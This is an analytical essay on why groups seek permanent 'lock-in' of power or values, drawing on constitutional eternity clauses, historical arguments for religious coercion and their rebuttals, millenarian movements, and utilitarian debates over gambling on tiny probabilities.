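Suppose a group controls half of the world. If nothing fixes the present division, the group's share will drift over the coming centuries to either everything or nothing, with equal chances. Expanders would be indifferent to an offer to freeze the division, because they value both a safe half and an even chance of the whole at 0.5. A group that values resources by their square root would want the freeze, because it values the frozen half at about 0.71 and the drift at only 0.5. It would give up as much as half of its holding to get the freeze, since it values a safe quarter of the world at 0.5. Homesteaders would give up nearly all of their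 half if they had to, because on their curve a safe 1.4 per cent of the world is as good as an even chance of having everything.

People who believe the stakes are unlimited have reason to gamble on winning permanence, and those whose values can be fully satisfied have reason to lock in what they already have. Either motive can lead to a state that later generations cannot reverse.

The Expanders are indifferent only because the drift is fair. If they expected their share to shrink, they would want the freeze too. If they had a 60 per cent chance, by their own estimate, of ending up with everything, they would refuse the freeze, while the square-root group would still accept it at the same odds. A growing movement with linear values might therefore oppose any permanent settlement until it could impose its own.

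Groups that seek lock-in as insurance may want to preserve very different arrangements. Homesteaders with a tenth of the world want a settlement that leaves the rest to others. A dynasty that already rules everyone may be just as limited in what it wants, but it would want to make its rule permanent.

### Clauses that no majority may change

People who write constitutions often seek insurance of this kind. Nearly all modern constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, and many forbid certain amendments altogether, through what lawyers call eternity clauses.

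The best known is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, West Germany's 1949 constitution. It forbids amendments that affect the country's division into federal states, the states' role in making laws, or basic principles that include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which had given the Nazis a seemingly legal way to dismantle the Weimar Republic. They did not expect a clause to stop another dictatorship, but Thomas Dehler, later West Germany's first justice minister, argued that it would at least prevent a dictator from claiming to have set the constitution aside legally.

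French republicans had done something similar in 1884, when they banned any amendment to the republican form of government after more than a decade of quarrels with monarchists. *Eternity Clauses in Post-Conflict and Post-Authoritarian Constitution-Making* describes the same motive in countries emerging from war or dictatorship, where drafters make the core of a hard-won political deal unamendable to protect it. They fear losing something they value, much like the square-root group with its half of the world.

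Dynasties have wanted the same security. The King's Law of 1665 declared absolute monarchy permanent in Denmark and Norway, but Norway adopted a constitution in 1814 and Denmark did so in 1849. Albania's 1925 constitution banned amendments to the republican form of government. Three years later, President Ahmet Zogu declared himself king, and a new constitution banned amendments to the monarchy instead.

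About four in five of the national constitutions in force at the end of 2015 had at least one clause that ruled out some amendments or made them harder than others. Some of these clauses apply only for a limited time or during emergencies. Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, compared the European Union's members and some of their neighbours, 37 countries in all. Seventeen had very few limits on what an amendment could change, while Germany, Norway, Portugal, Turkey and three others had the most. They found no tendency for countries with easy amendment procedures to have more bans, although that pattern would be expected if drafters treated bans and difficult procedures as alternative forms of insurance.

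Some courts enforce the bans. Garoupa and Botelho report that judges in Turkey and the Czech Republic struck down amendments for violating explicit eternity clauses, and that Slovakia's constitutional court struck one down although the country's constitution has no such clause. Roznai (2014) argues that an amendment can be unconstitutional because the power to amend is inherently limited. But judges can protect a clause only as long as people with power obey their rulings.

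### How long constitutions last

Constitutions also give a rough idea of d for ordinary political arrangements. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutions of independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. They estimate that half of all constitutions end by the age of 18 and that only 19 per cent reach 50. A constant yearly risk of nearly 4 per cent would also end half of them by 18.

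Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at nineteen years. A passage from the book quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives lower yearly risks, peaking at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen and falling to 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. These risks don't fit a halfway point of nineteen years well, since a risk that never exceeded 27 in 1,000 would leave about 60 per cent of constitutions in force at that age. A reasonable figure for d is between 2 and 4 per cent, which gives an expected life of 25 to 50 years. To last a million years on average, an arrangement would need a yearly risk of one in a million.

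The end of a constitution does not reliably show when anyone lost power. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions between 1844 and the time of the study, but Elkins and his co-authors describe its government as authoritarian throughout. Colombia changed regime several times under a single constitution.

Making a constitution rigid may shorten its life. Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat is usually an ambitious head of government who finds the limits on office too tight. If the rules are easy to amend, such a leader can change them and keep the constitution. If not, replacing the whole document may be easier. They estimate that a constitution that is easier than average to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is harder than average. The comparison adjusts for wars, coups, wealth and other factors, but it can't rule out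 that troubled countries choose rigid rules in the first place. It also measures how hard a constitution is to amend in general, so it doesn't directly estimate the effect of an eternity clause.

Anyone who wants to lock in a set of values faces a dilemma, since a rigid text may break and a flexible one may survive only because later generations rewrite it. Norway's 1814 constitution forbids changes to its "spirit" but leaves the details open to amendment. According to the news site The Local, Ginsburg and Melton credit this flexibility for its survival, and note that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years.

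Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after its revolution, listed 15 unamendable principles. These included a contested economic programme of collective ownership of the main means of production and democratic planning of the economy. The country joined the European Communities in 1986, and its politicians soon found the list too restrictive. Despite the ban, they rewrote the list by ordinary amendment, replacing collective ownership with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative property.

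### Rulers who want to stay

Presidents who refuse to leave office want a more personal kind of permanence. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, a survey published in 2020, covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term limits tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. None of them ignored the constitution outright. Two thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents drafted a new one, turned to friendly judges, installed a loyal successor or delayed elections.

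About a third of the presidents who tried to stay in office failed, mostly because of popular resistance. Only Colombia's court stopped an attempt, when it prevented President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Courts played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts.

An eternity clause can fail to prevent change. The constitution of Honduras forbade any amendment to its articles on the presidential term, but a court removed the limit anyway. Defense One (2020) describes similar rulings in Bolivia and in Nicaragua, where President Daniel Ortega successfully argued that term limits violated his human rights. But the one-term limit in Mexico's 1917 constitution has held. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the constitution's great legitimacy. They contrast it with Brazil's 1934 constitution, which few people defended when President Getúlio Vargas declared it void after three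 years.

The survey records what presidents did but cannot show their motives. None of this behaviour requires unlimited stakes. A president who expects to be prosecuted after leaving office, or who merely enjoys the position, has enough reason to hold on to it.

The horizon formula suggests a limit to what such a ruler should risk. Someone who cares only about their own years in power gains nothing after death, so their yearly chance of dying serves as r. If that chance is 3 per cent, reducing the yearly chance of overthrow from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the ruler's expected time in power from under 8 years to 25. Reducing it further to 0.01 per cent adds only about eight more years. Founders of dynasties and believers in a doctrine have reason to keep making sacrifices for more security, because what they care about can continue after they die.

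### Doubt as a reason to wait

A group with unlimited stakes and a long horizon may still have good reason to delay lock-in, because if it locks in a mistake, it loses nearly everything it could have achieved.

Suppose a movement rules the world and could make its doctrine permanent today. It is 80 per cent confident that the doctrine is right about what makes a future good, and it regards a future locked into the wrong doctrine as worthless. Locking in now is therefore worth 80 per cent of the best possible future. The movement could instead spend a generation on study and debate, which it expects to settle the question. It sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose power in the meantime and achieve nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 90 per cent of the best possible future, so the movement should wait.

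Under these assumptions, the movement should lock in its doctrine at once only if its confidence is greater than its chance of keeping power while it waits. The size of the stakes doesn't affect this comparison unless waiting also has a fixed drawback, such as the price of the study or a generation's impatience. If the movement is 80 per cent confident and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power, waiting gains it 10 units when the best future is worth 100, and 10 billion when it is worth 100 billion. For a movement this doubtful, a large enough goal makes any fixed drawback of waiting trivial.

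Mistakes do less damage if values are satiable, meaning that a small part of the world is enough to achieve most of what matters. The movement can then leave that part open to the alternatives, lock its favoured doctrine into the rest, and get most of what it wants whichever doctrine is right. With linear values, a hundredth of the world can secure only a hundredth of the value.

A movement that believes the stakes are unlimited and has no doubt about its ideology gains nothing from further study, so even a tiny risk of losing power can be a reason to seek lock-in early. If it had doubts, the same stakes would be a reason to wait. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws a similar connection, contrasting fanatics, who resist further reflection, with a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who has doubts and so remains open to changing his mind.

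But this openness may not be enough to make someone wait. In the example, a movement should still lock in its doctrine immediately if it is 95 per cent confident, or if it is only 80 per cent confident but sees a 25 per cent chance of losing power. Fear of rivals can therefore lead a group that has doubts to make the same decision as one that is certain, particularly if it believes its rivals would lock in their own values.

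Doubt also doesn't restrain people who don't think their values are the kind of thing that can be mistaken. The Homesteaders may want their customs to last because the customs are theirs, whether or not philosophers would approve. They would see a later change of mind as value drift, and preventing that is part of what they want from lock-in.

Finnveden and colleagues consider how far an institution might go to prevent such a change. It could suppress any reasoning that might alter its values, even if this meant halting progress in philosophy, or it could halt technological and social change altogether. They also raise the possibility that all institutions willing to pursue philosophical questions far enough would behave in much the same way. If so, only institutions that refused to pursue some of those questions could keep different values permanently. Refusing would be easiest for people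 who were already sure of the answers. Halting all technological change would suit some of the Homesteaders but would stop the Expanders, who need better spacecraft to fill the universe.

MacAskill recommends that people who think they could be wrong aim for viatopia, his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society would face very little risk of catastrophe, leave room for many moral views and make important decisions through careful reflection. He argues that we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake.

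But waiting also needs some protection, because a less patient group could use the delay to impose its doctrine. Finnveden and colleagues point out that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive. The German Basic Law attempts a compromise. Article 79(3) places democracy and human dignity beyond amendment, but Article 146 lets the German people replace the whole document with a freely adopted constitution.

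## Religions that promise eternal reward or punishment

Anyone who believes that people who die in error go to hell forever has a strong reason not to wait, since some of those people will die in the meantime. For more than a thousand years, Christian writers used this belief to justify forcing people into the Church. Their favourite text was a line in Luke's Gospel, "compel them to come in", from a parable about a host who fills his house with strangers after his invited guests refuse to come. According to Goldie, in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, English preachers still used the line this way in the seventeenth century, following Augustine's reading of it.

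### The case for compulsion

Augustine was a bishop in Roman North Africa, where a rival church, the Donatists, had broken away from the Catholics after a quarrel over a bishop of Carthage. At first he thought Catholics should win them back by argument alone, because threats would only fill the Church with false converts. According to a book on the Catholic website Fisheaters, he took this view in a letter of 392, promising that his side would not rely on fear of the state. By 408, when he wrote *Letter 93*, he had changed his mind. Emperors had imposed fines and exile on the Donatists, and his home town, once entirely Donatist, had become Catholic and now seemed to detest the schism. He compares the laws to tying up an enemy who is delirious with fever and running towards his death. He admits that some patients are incurable, but says this is no reason to give up medicine.

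When Augustine wrote *Letter 185* in about 417, some Donatists were threatening to burn themselves to death if the authorities enforced the laws against them. He asks whether Christians should abandon everyone else to the eternal fires of hell for fear of these brief ones. He imagines a crowded house that rescuers know "with absolute certainty" is about to fall. He thinks they should act even if they could save only one person and all the others would jump from the windows in protest.

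The argument's premises are that people outside the Church have no chance of salvation, that force gives them some chance, and that the harm done by force ends with this life. Given these premises, the believer described earlier, who always picks the option with the better chance of the infinite good, should use force however small its chance of success and however much earthly suffering it causes. In the analogy of the falling house, the deaths of those who jump don't change this conclusion, because the house would have killed them anyway.

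Augustine changed his mind about coercion because he came to believe that it usually worked. The conversion of his town would have been irrelevant if a one-in-a-million chance of success had been enough for him. He also praised the emperor's law for stopping short of the death penalty.

In *Question 11. Heresy*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas argues that corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul, is much graver than forging money, which only supports life on earth. Since rulers put forgers to death, he concludes, they have even more reason to execute heretics. His argument is based on what heretics deserve and doesn't depend on estimating anyone's chances of salvation.

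Aquinas's account of what the Church should do is closer to a calculation. The Church first warns a heretic twice, hoping to win him back. If he remains stubborn, it gives up that hope and, for "the salvation of others", hands him over to the state for execution. Aquinas quotes Jerome, who described the heretic Arius as a single spark in Alexandria that set the whole world on fire.

Suppose a heretic who has ignored two warnings still has a chance r of repenting if he lives, and that he raises the chance of damnation by e for each of n neighbours. If the aim is to lose as few souls as possible, execution is better when

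n × e > r

With a thousand neighbours, a one-in-10,000 risk to each and a 5 per cent chance of repentance, execution saves a twentieth of a soul on average. The formula leaves out the heretic's earthly life. Aquinas gives a reason for this when he discusses people who return to the Church, relapse and then repent again. He argues that charity obliges us to wish others earthly goods, including life, only so far as these serve someone's salvation. He says the Church should let such people do penance but leave them to be executed, because sparing them would encourage others to lapse. Since penance keeps the way to salvation open for them, the chance of repentance, r, no longer counts against execution, and under the formula any risk to the neighbours is enough to justify it.

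But Aquinas did not apply this reasoning to everyone. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he holds that Christians should not force people who have never accepted the faith to believe, although they may fight such people to stop them from obstructing it. He allows force against heretics because they have broken a promise. The value of salvation cannot explain this distinction, since a pagan's soul is worth as much as a heretic's. Aquinas followed a moral rule about voluntary belief even with infinite stakes.

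### Doubt about doctrine

The comparison with forgery works only if a court can recognise a false doctrine as reliably as a false coin. In 1553 the Geneva authorities burned Michael Servetus alive for denying the Trinity, after a prosecution led by the Protestant reformer John Calvin. In response, Castellio argued in *About Heretics* that doctrine is much harder to judge than conduct. He observed that Jews, Turks and Christians all agree that brigands and traitors are evil, and nobody writes books to prove it. Christians have argued about baptism, free will and the Lord's Supper for centuries, and he thought they would have stopped if the truth were obvious.

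Kilcullen and Kukathas, in *Bayle & Religious Conflict*, report that Calvin answered that if long disputes showed nobody could be sure of the truth, everything would be in doubt, even the existence of God. He also denied that his argument gave Catholics a right to persecute Protestants, on the grounds that the Protestants were right.

A ruler who doubts his own religion can still have reason to force it on others. Suppose he thinks his church has a 30 per cent chance of being the only way to heaven and an Anabaptist's church has a 10 per cent chance. If he can change the Anabaptist's mind by force, he triples the Anabaptist's chance of salvation by his own estimate. His uncertainty would stop him only if he thought the other church was at least as likely to be right, or if force itself did spiritual harm.

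Castellio argued that persecution loses more souls than it gains, because outsiders who see Christians burning each other come to hate the gospel. David Joris, an Anabaptist who pleaded for Servetus, argued that killing a man in his error damns him forever, whereas a living man may still change his mind. Both arguments accept that the stakes are eternal, so a persecutor who cared only about the number of souls saved would have to answer them.

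### Whether force can save anyone

A more direct objection is that salvation requires sincere belief, which nobody can produce by force. Locke, in *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), argues that prison and the loss of property cannot change what people think is true. Such penalties can make someone attend church, but a person who worships in a way they believe displeases God only adds hypocrisy to their other sins. The French Protestant Pierre Bayle, in *Philosophical Commentary on the Words of the Gospel*, responds similarly to Augustine's example of the man with a fever. Tying up a delirious man saves his life even if he objects, but a heretic must consent to be saved.

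Augustine reported that many Donatists who had only pretended to convert came to believe after hearing Catholic preaching for a while. He held that fear could not itself convince them, but it made them listen. Jonas Proast, an Anglican priest, used the same idea against Locke's claim that force cannot produce belief. He defended the idea in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691), arguing that force may help "indirectly and at a distance". Mel'nikov, in *Jonas Proast*, calls Proast's attack on the claim decisive. Tate finds that Locke dropped the claim in his later replies but kept other arguments for toleration.

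Proast's point leaves open how often coercion works, and Bayle thought it rarely did. People under threat judge arguments poorly, and punishment often makes sincere believers hold to their religion more firmly. Pagan persecutors had also got great numbers of Christians to conform, so mass conformity doesn't show that a religion is true. Augustine's evidence is further weakened because the converts who thanked him for the laws were subject to them, and it would have been risky to tell a bishop that they still preferred the Donatists.

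Force may work better on children than on adults. When Louis XIV suppressed Protestantism in France in the 1680s, his officials took children from Protestant parents and had them raised as Catholics. A church that controlled education for centuries could probably produce sincere believers, even if it never changed an adult's mind. If a child's upbringing affects their chance of heaven, lasting control of upbringing affects the chances of everyone yet to be born. This gives the theological argument a connection to lock-in that persecuting individual heretics lacks. Augustine and Aquinas don't draw this conclusion in the texts discussed here, where they ask for laws against the heretics of their own time.

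Locke also doubted that persecutors were trying to save souls. The Bible says that adulterers and the greedy will not enter heaven either, yet the same rulers who burned people over obscure points of doctrine left these sins unpunished. He concluded that the rulers wanted power. His comparison is a useful test of whether people believe in the infinite stakes they profess, because those who put salvation first should attack the most common causes of damnation. The test isn't conclusive, since a ruler could think that heresy spreads more easily than adultery or is harder to repent of.

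### The same licence for everyone

Bayle had personal reasons to write about persecution. After he published a book defending Protestants, the French authorities could not catch him, so they imprisoned his brother Jacob, who died in his cell in 1685. Bayle's *Commentary*, published the following year, argues that if God had commanded believers to establish the truth by fire and sword, every sect would have to do so for its own doctrine, because each would believe its doctrine was the truth and acting against conscience is the worst of sins.

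Bayle's example is a Socinian, a member of a sect that rejected the Trinity. If this man accepts the command and believes in Socinianism, he cannot leave other Christians in peace without sinning. Bayle can think of only a few excuses for him. He may read the command figuratively, think carrying it out is someone else's job, doubt Socinianism, or think any religion is good enough. Each excuse removes a premise the argument for coercion needs, so any one of them is enough to keep the peace.

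A persecuted church that learns from its persecutors that God commands force will also use that argument against them wherever it is in the majority. Bayle observes that Jesuits in England, where Catholics were weak, said that nobody should force a conscience, while Jesuits in France said the opposite. He predicts, in a passage that also appears in his *De la Tolérance*, that until the Last Judgement "the strong will oppress the weak in good conscience".

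Locke also uses this disagreement to make an argument about odds. He grants, for the sake of argument, that force could change people's beliefs, but he argues that there is only one true way to heaven and that princes differ in religion as much as in everything else. If twenty princes impose twenty religions and one of them is true, force will lead one country towards heaven and nineteen away from it, and people's eternal fate will depend on where they were born. Toleration does better only if people left to themselves find the truth more than one time in twenty. Locke assumed they would, as he trusted ordinary reason more than royal courts.

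A prince who is certain of his religion can reply that he is choosing a policy for his own country, not for all twenty. Bayle answers that the prince's example will encourage the other nineteen. He also argues, in Kilcullen and Kukathas's summary of the later parts of the *Commentary*, that Christ would have foreseen that Christians would disagree, so an order to persecute would have been an order for endless war, which a good God could not give. Locke came to use a similar argument. In a 1704 passage in *Locke on Toleration* (2010), Proast describes Locke as trying to prove that if one magistrate must use force for the true religion, every magistrate who thinks his religion true must do the same.

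Pascal's Wager faces a similar difficulty, known as the many-gods objection. Pascal considers only the Christian God and no god at all, but his argument also supports worshipping any other god who might give an infinite reward to his own worshippers and nobody else. The philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did.

Both objections show that an argument for one creed is equally an argument for its rivals. The many-gods objection applies to a single undecided person, who can respond by comparing probabilities and worshipping the most likely god. Bayle's objection, however, concerns people who have already made that comparison and disagree about the result. Advising them to follow the most likely god doesn't resolve their disagreement, because each of them thinks they already do. If they all believe that force can save souls, they will fight, and the strongest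 sect will win, whether or not it has the best arguments.

Bayle's respect for conscience seems to excuse a persecutor who sincerely believes that persecution is a duty. According to Kilcullen and Kukathas, he replied that such people are rarely sincere and that persecution stirs up hatred, which is itself a sin. He added that even sincere persecutors must be kept out of power. Society should not punish them for their beliefs, but it may take precautions so that they can never act on those beliefs.

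### When worldly power buys no salvation

Many doctrines imply that control of the state changes nobody's eternal prospects, so infinite stakes give their believers no reason to seek it. If God alone decides who is saved, conquest can't save anyone. If each person needs an inner faith that no ruler can produce, a ruler can at most protect the preachers. If God has promised to end history in his own time, the faithful will win whatever happens, so they gain nothing by taking risks for an early victory. Joris appealed to this last idea when he reminded the Genevans of the parable in which a farmer tells his servants to leave the weeds among the wheat until the harvest.

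These doctrines remove one reason for coercion but leave others. Calvin taught that God had already chosen whom to save, but he still thought Christian rulers had a duty to punish heresy. He also taught that subjects should obey their rulers without resistance. People with the same beliefs about heaven and hell could thus be persecutors in Geneva and, for much of the seventeenth century, loyal subjects of a Catholic king in France, depending on whether they held power.

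The Amish, a Christian farming people in North America, take withdrawal much further. They generally refuse military service and public office, and they make few demands on government. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1972, Amish parents in Wisconsin objected to a law that kept children in school until age sixteen. The parents believed that sending their children to high school would endanger both their own salvation and their children's. Although they believed the stakes were infinite, they asked only for an exemption from a year or two of school, which the court granted.

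Jehovah's Witnesses expect God to destroy all human governments soon and to give the faithful eternal life. They believe the wicked will be destroyed forever rather than tormented eternally. They put their effort into preaching, and they don't vote, stand for office or fight in wars. Fear of risk doesn't explain this restraint. In Nazi Germany, imprisoned Witnesses could often win release by signing a statement that renounced their faith, and most refused. Their belief in infinite stakes led them to accept enormous danger in order to obey God, which didn't require power over anyone else.

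### Movements that fought for the last days

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century movement that baptised adults instead of infants. Another branch of the movement won control of the city council in Münster, Germany, in February 1534 and drove out residents who refused baptism. Their prophet, Jan Matthys, taught that Münster was the New Jerusalem and that the world would end by Easter. At Easter, he rode out with a handful of followers against the army besieging the city, and the soldiers killed him. His successor, Jan of Leiden, had himself crowned king and held out until the city fell in June 1535.

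In China, Hong Xiuquan failed the imperial examinations several times and came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus, with a mission to rid the world of demons. His Taiping armies captured Nanjing in 1853 and ruled a "Heavenly Kingdom" from there until 1864. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes more than twenty million deaths to the war.

Islamic State declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria in 2014 and demanded the allegiance of all Muslims. Its propaganda emphasized a prophecy about a great battle at Dabiq, a small Syrian town. When rebels backed by Turkey captured Dabiq in 2016, the group said the real battle was still to come. It lost its last territory in Syria in 2019.

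These movements share a doctrine, absent among the Amish and the Witnesses, that believers themselves must bring about God's kingdom in a particular place. In Münster, believers thought that being inside the walls would decide who survived the judgement. Islamic State taught that living under the caliphate was a religious duty. Such a doctrine ties salvation to territory, which gives believers a reason to fight for it. The Witnesses also expect the end soon, but they don't have that reason to fight.

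The three cases give less support to the idea of a calculated gamble. Matthys apparently expected God to give him victory, and Hong believed his orders came from heaven, so they may not have thought they were taking a risk. Some of their followers may have had doubts and joined because of what was at stake, but we can't infer how many from the outcome of the battles.

The movements also differed in how much they cared about permanence. The believers in Münster expected the world to end by Easter, so they only had to hold the city until Christ arrived. The Taiping founded a dynasty, and Hong's teenage son succeeded him shortly before Nanjing fell. Islamic State's motto, "remaining and expanding", comes closest to expressing a wish for lock-in. But these three movements don't show how often people who believe in eternal stakes try to seize territory, because all three became famous for doing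 so. Most of the world's Christians and Muslims believe in some form of heaven and hell, and very few of them have joined a similar movement.

### A survey on eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, offers survey evidence on how many people today want others to suffer forever. The authors surveyed 3,082 people in six countries and analysed the answers of 1,084. Respondents met a combined test if they gave three answers:

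- They agreed that humanity ought to build a hell if there isn't one already, so that evil people would suffer terribly and without end.
- Asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, they chose "forever".
- They said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this fate.

Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met the test, as did between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Requiring three answers helps to exclude people who agree with every statement or misread a question.

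The figures are rough. The analysis excludes nearly two thirds of the people surveyed, and the rest may not be typical of their countries. If the remaining respondents were evenly divided among the countries, each had about 180, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points from chance alone. Their answers also had no consequences, so someone angry about murderers may choose "forever" in a survey but recoil from the idea of actually building a hell.

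The results don't divide simply by religion either. Pakistan, where nearly everyone is Muslim, is in the lower group, and China, where the ruling party is officially atheist, is in the higher one. The wish for endless punishment may have more to do with anger at wrongdoers than with beliefs about the afterlife.

The test measures whether people want to punish, not whether they want to entrench a creed. None of the three answers concerns who should rule, which religion should prevail or what risks would be worth taking to secure it. A man-made hell would need guardians who never changed their minds, so anyone who seriously planned one would need some kind of lock-in. But a respondent could want eternal torment for murderers and still be content to let others vote and worship as they please.

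## Total utilitarianism and the value of the far future

Someone with no religion can believe the stakes are nearly as large as heaven and hell if they count the people who might one day live. Total utilitarians hold that the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in every life it contains. For them, one more happy life adds the same amount whether a thousand other people exist or a trillion, and whether it is lived now or in a billion years. The Expanders hold a simple version of this theory.

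Someone who values happy lives linearly will also value resources almost linearly at the scale of galaxies. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that people could repeat the arrangement of matter and energy that produces the most wellbeing in each region of space, and that what happened in one region would not change the value of another. Twice as many galaxies would then allow about twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and they contain roughly 10²² stars.

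How much utilitarians gain by ruling every galaxy depends on what their rivals would otherwise do with theirs. Suppose the utilitarians hold a tenth of the reachable universe and their rivals produce 90 per cent as much wellbeing from each galaxy as they would. If a failed bid for control leaves the rivals in charge of everything, the utilitarians break even at a 10 per cent chance of winning. This is the same threshold as if the rivals produced nothing of value, because the rivals do equally well with each galaxy whether they keep it in peace or win it in a fight. But if the struggle also carries a 5 per cent risk of destroying everyone's future, the utilitarians need a 58 per cent chance of winning if that disaster is avoided. With a 10 per cent risk, no chance of winning is high enough. If the rivals' galaxies were worthless to the utilitarians, a 5 per cent risk would raise the threshold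 only to about 10.5 per cent. Utilitarians who think well of their rivals therefore have strong reasons to avoid a dangerous fight.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others, which would make most neighbours' galaxies nearly worthless by utilitarian standards. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how altruists should try to influence the distant future, leaves the question open. It observes that almost every way of arranging matter fails to make a car, yet nobody expects General Motors to fail to make one, so the answer depends on how people are likely to use their galaxies. It also doubts that many of us would exchange ten years as good as our best moments for three days of the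 best possible experience followed by years of nothing much. The paper admits that this is weak evidence about minds unlike ours.

### A long shot at a near-best future

*No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them happy and free to live almost as they like. They have ended war and restored the natural world, but they never leave the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this safe option with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. A linear view strongly favours the gamble. Even if the utopia made perfect use of its one star, it would achieve about one part in 10²² of the value possible in the reachable universe, while the gamble would achieve about one part in 100,000 on average. The gamble would still have the higher expected value if its chance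 of success were one in a billion billion.

Few people would want anyone to take this gamble. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction when we could have a society like ours for certain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't recommend the gamble either, since someone can rank it higher and still think it wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. Anyone who accepts totalism, the utilitarian account of what makes a future good, can give this reply. It is harder for a full utilitarian to give. Utilitarians also hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and most of them rank uncertain consequences by expected value, so for them ranking the gamble higher comes very close to saying that it is right to take it.

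The comparison also assumes that the safe society stays in the solar system forever. If that society would instead settle a tenth of the reachable galaxies, the break-even probability for a bid goes back up from one in 10²² to one in ten. Two utilitarians with the same values could therefore accept very different odds because one expects humanity to stagnate without a decisive victory and the other expects it to spread into space anyway.

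### The dispute over tiny chances

A bid for power with a one-in-ten chance of success raises ordinary questions about risk, but one with a chance of one in 10²⁰ raises the problem of expected-value fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. The first will certainly save one person from malaria. The second funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future, and there is a minute chance that this donation, and only this donation, will allow infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

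Wilkinson finds this verdict counterintuitive too, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor guides. In one experiment, many respondents rated an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. Wilkinson reasons that if people misjudge chances of 1 per cent, we should not trust their intuitions about chances of one in a trillion.

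Another objection is that each of us lives only once and makes too few choices for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so if everyone accepted good long shots, some would succeed. This answer works for charitable donations. But like the earlier argument about the long run, it works badly for bids for permanent control, because one such bid could leave nobody able to take another long shot.

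*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to reject such gambles without accepting something else that seems wrong. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each seems worth making. The man makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

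There are three ways out:

- Accept every trade, including the last. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this result reckless, and they include the standard versions of utilitarianism among them.
- Refuse at some point, which is timid. It means that beyond that point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

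The paper says little about the last option and focuses on the problems with the other two. Reckless theories put the slightest chance of an infinite reward above any finite good, however certain. Timid theories make choices today depend on remote events. If value has a ceiling, for instance, the worth of a further gain depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and therefore on how much happiness there was in the past. In Wilkinson's example, a discovery about the welfare of ancient Egyptians could change which charity deserves $2,000, which seems absurd.

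In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that we can then stop using it without being irrational. Most people probably do this already. But he doesn't give a clear point at which to stop, and a zealot could keep using the theory until it no longer recommended what they wanted.

Fanaticism applies to disasters as well as prizes. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it to include the claim that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. A fanatic about expected value who considers seizing permanent control must therefore give enormous weight to the small chance that the new regime becomes a permanent dystopia. Fanaticism does not imply that the possible benefits outweigh this risk.

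### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave the best-known defence of risking the whole world on a bet. He was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that utilitarians should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing.

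Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Ten rounds raise the expected total by about 22 per cent but leave roughly one chance in 840 of having anything left. Someone who valued Earths by the square root of their number would refuse even the first round, because it would cut the expected value by 28 per cent.

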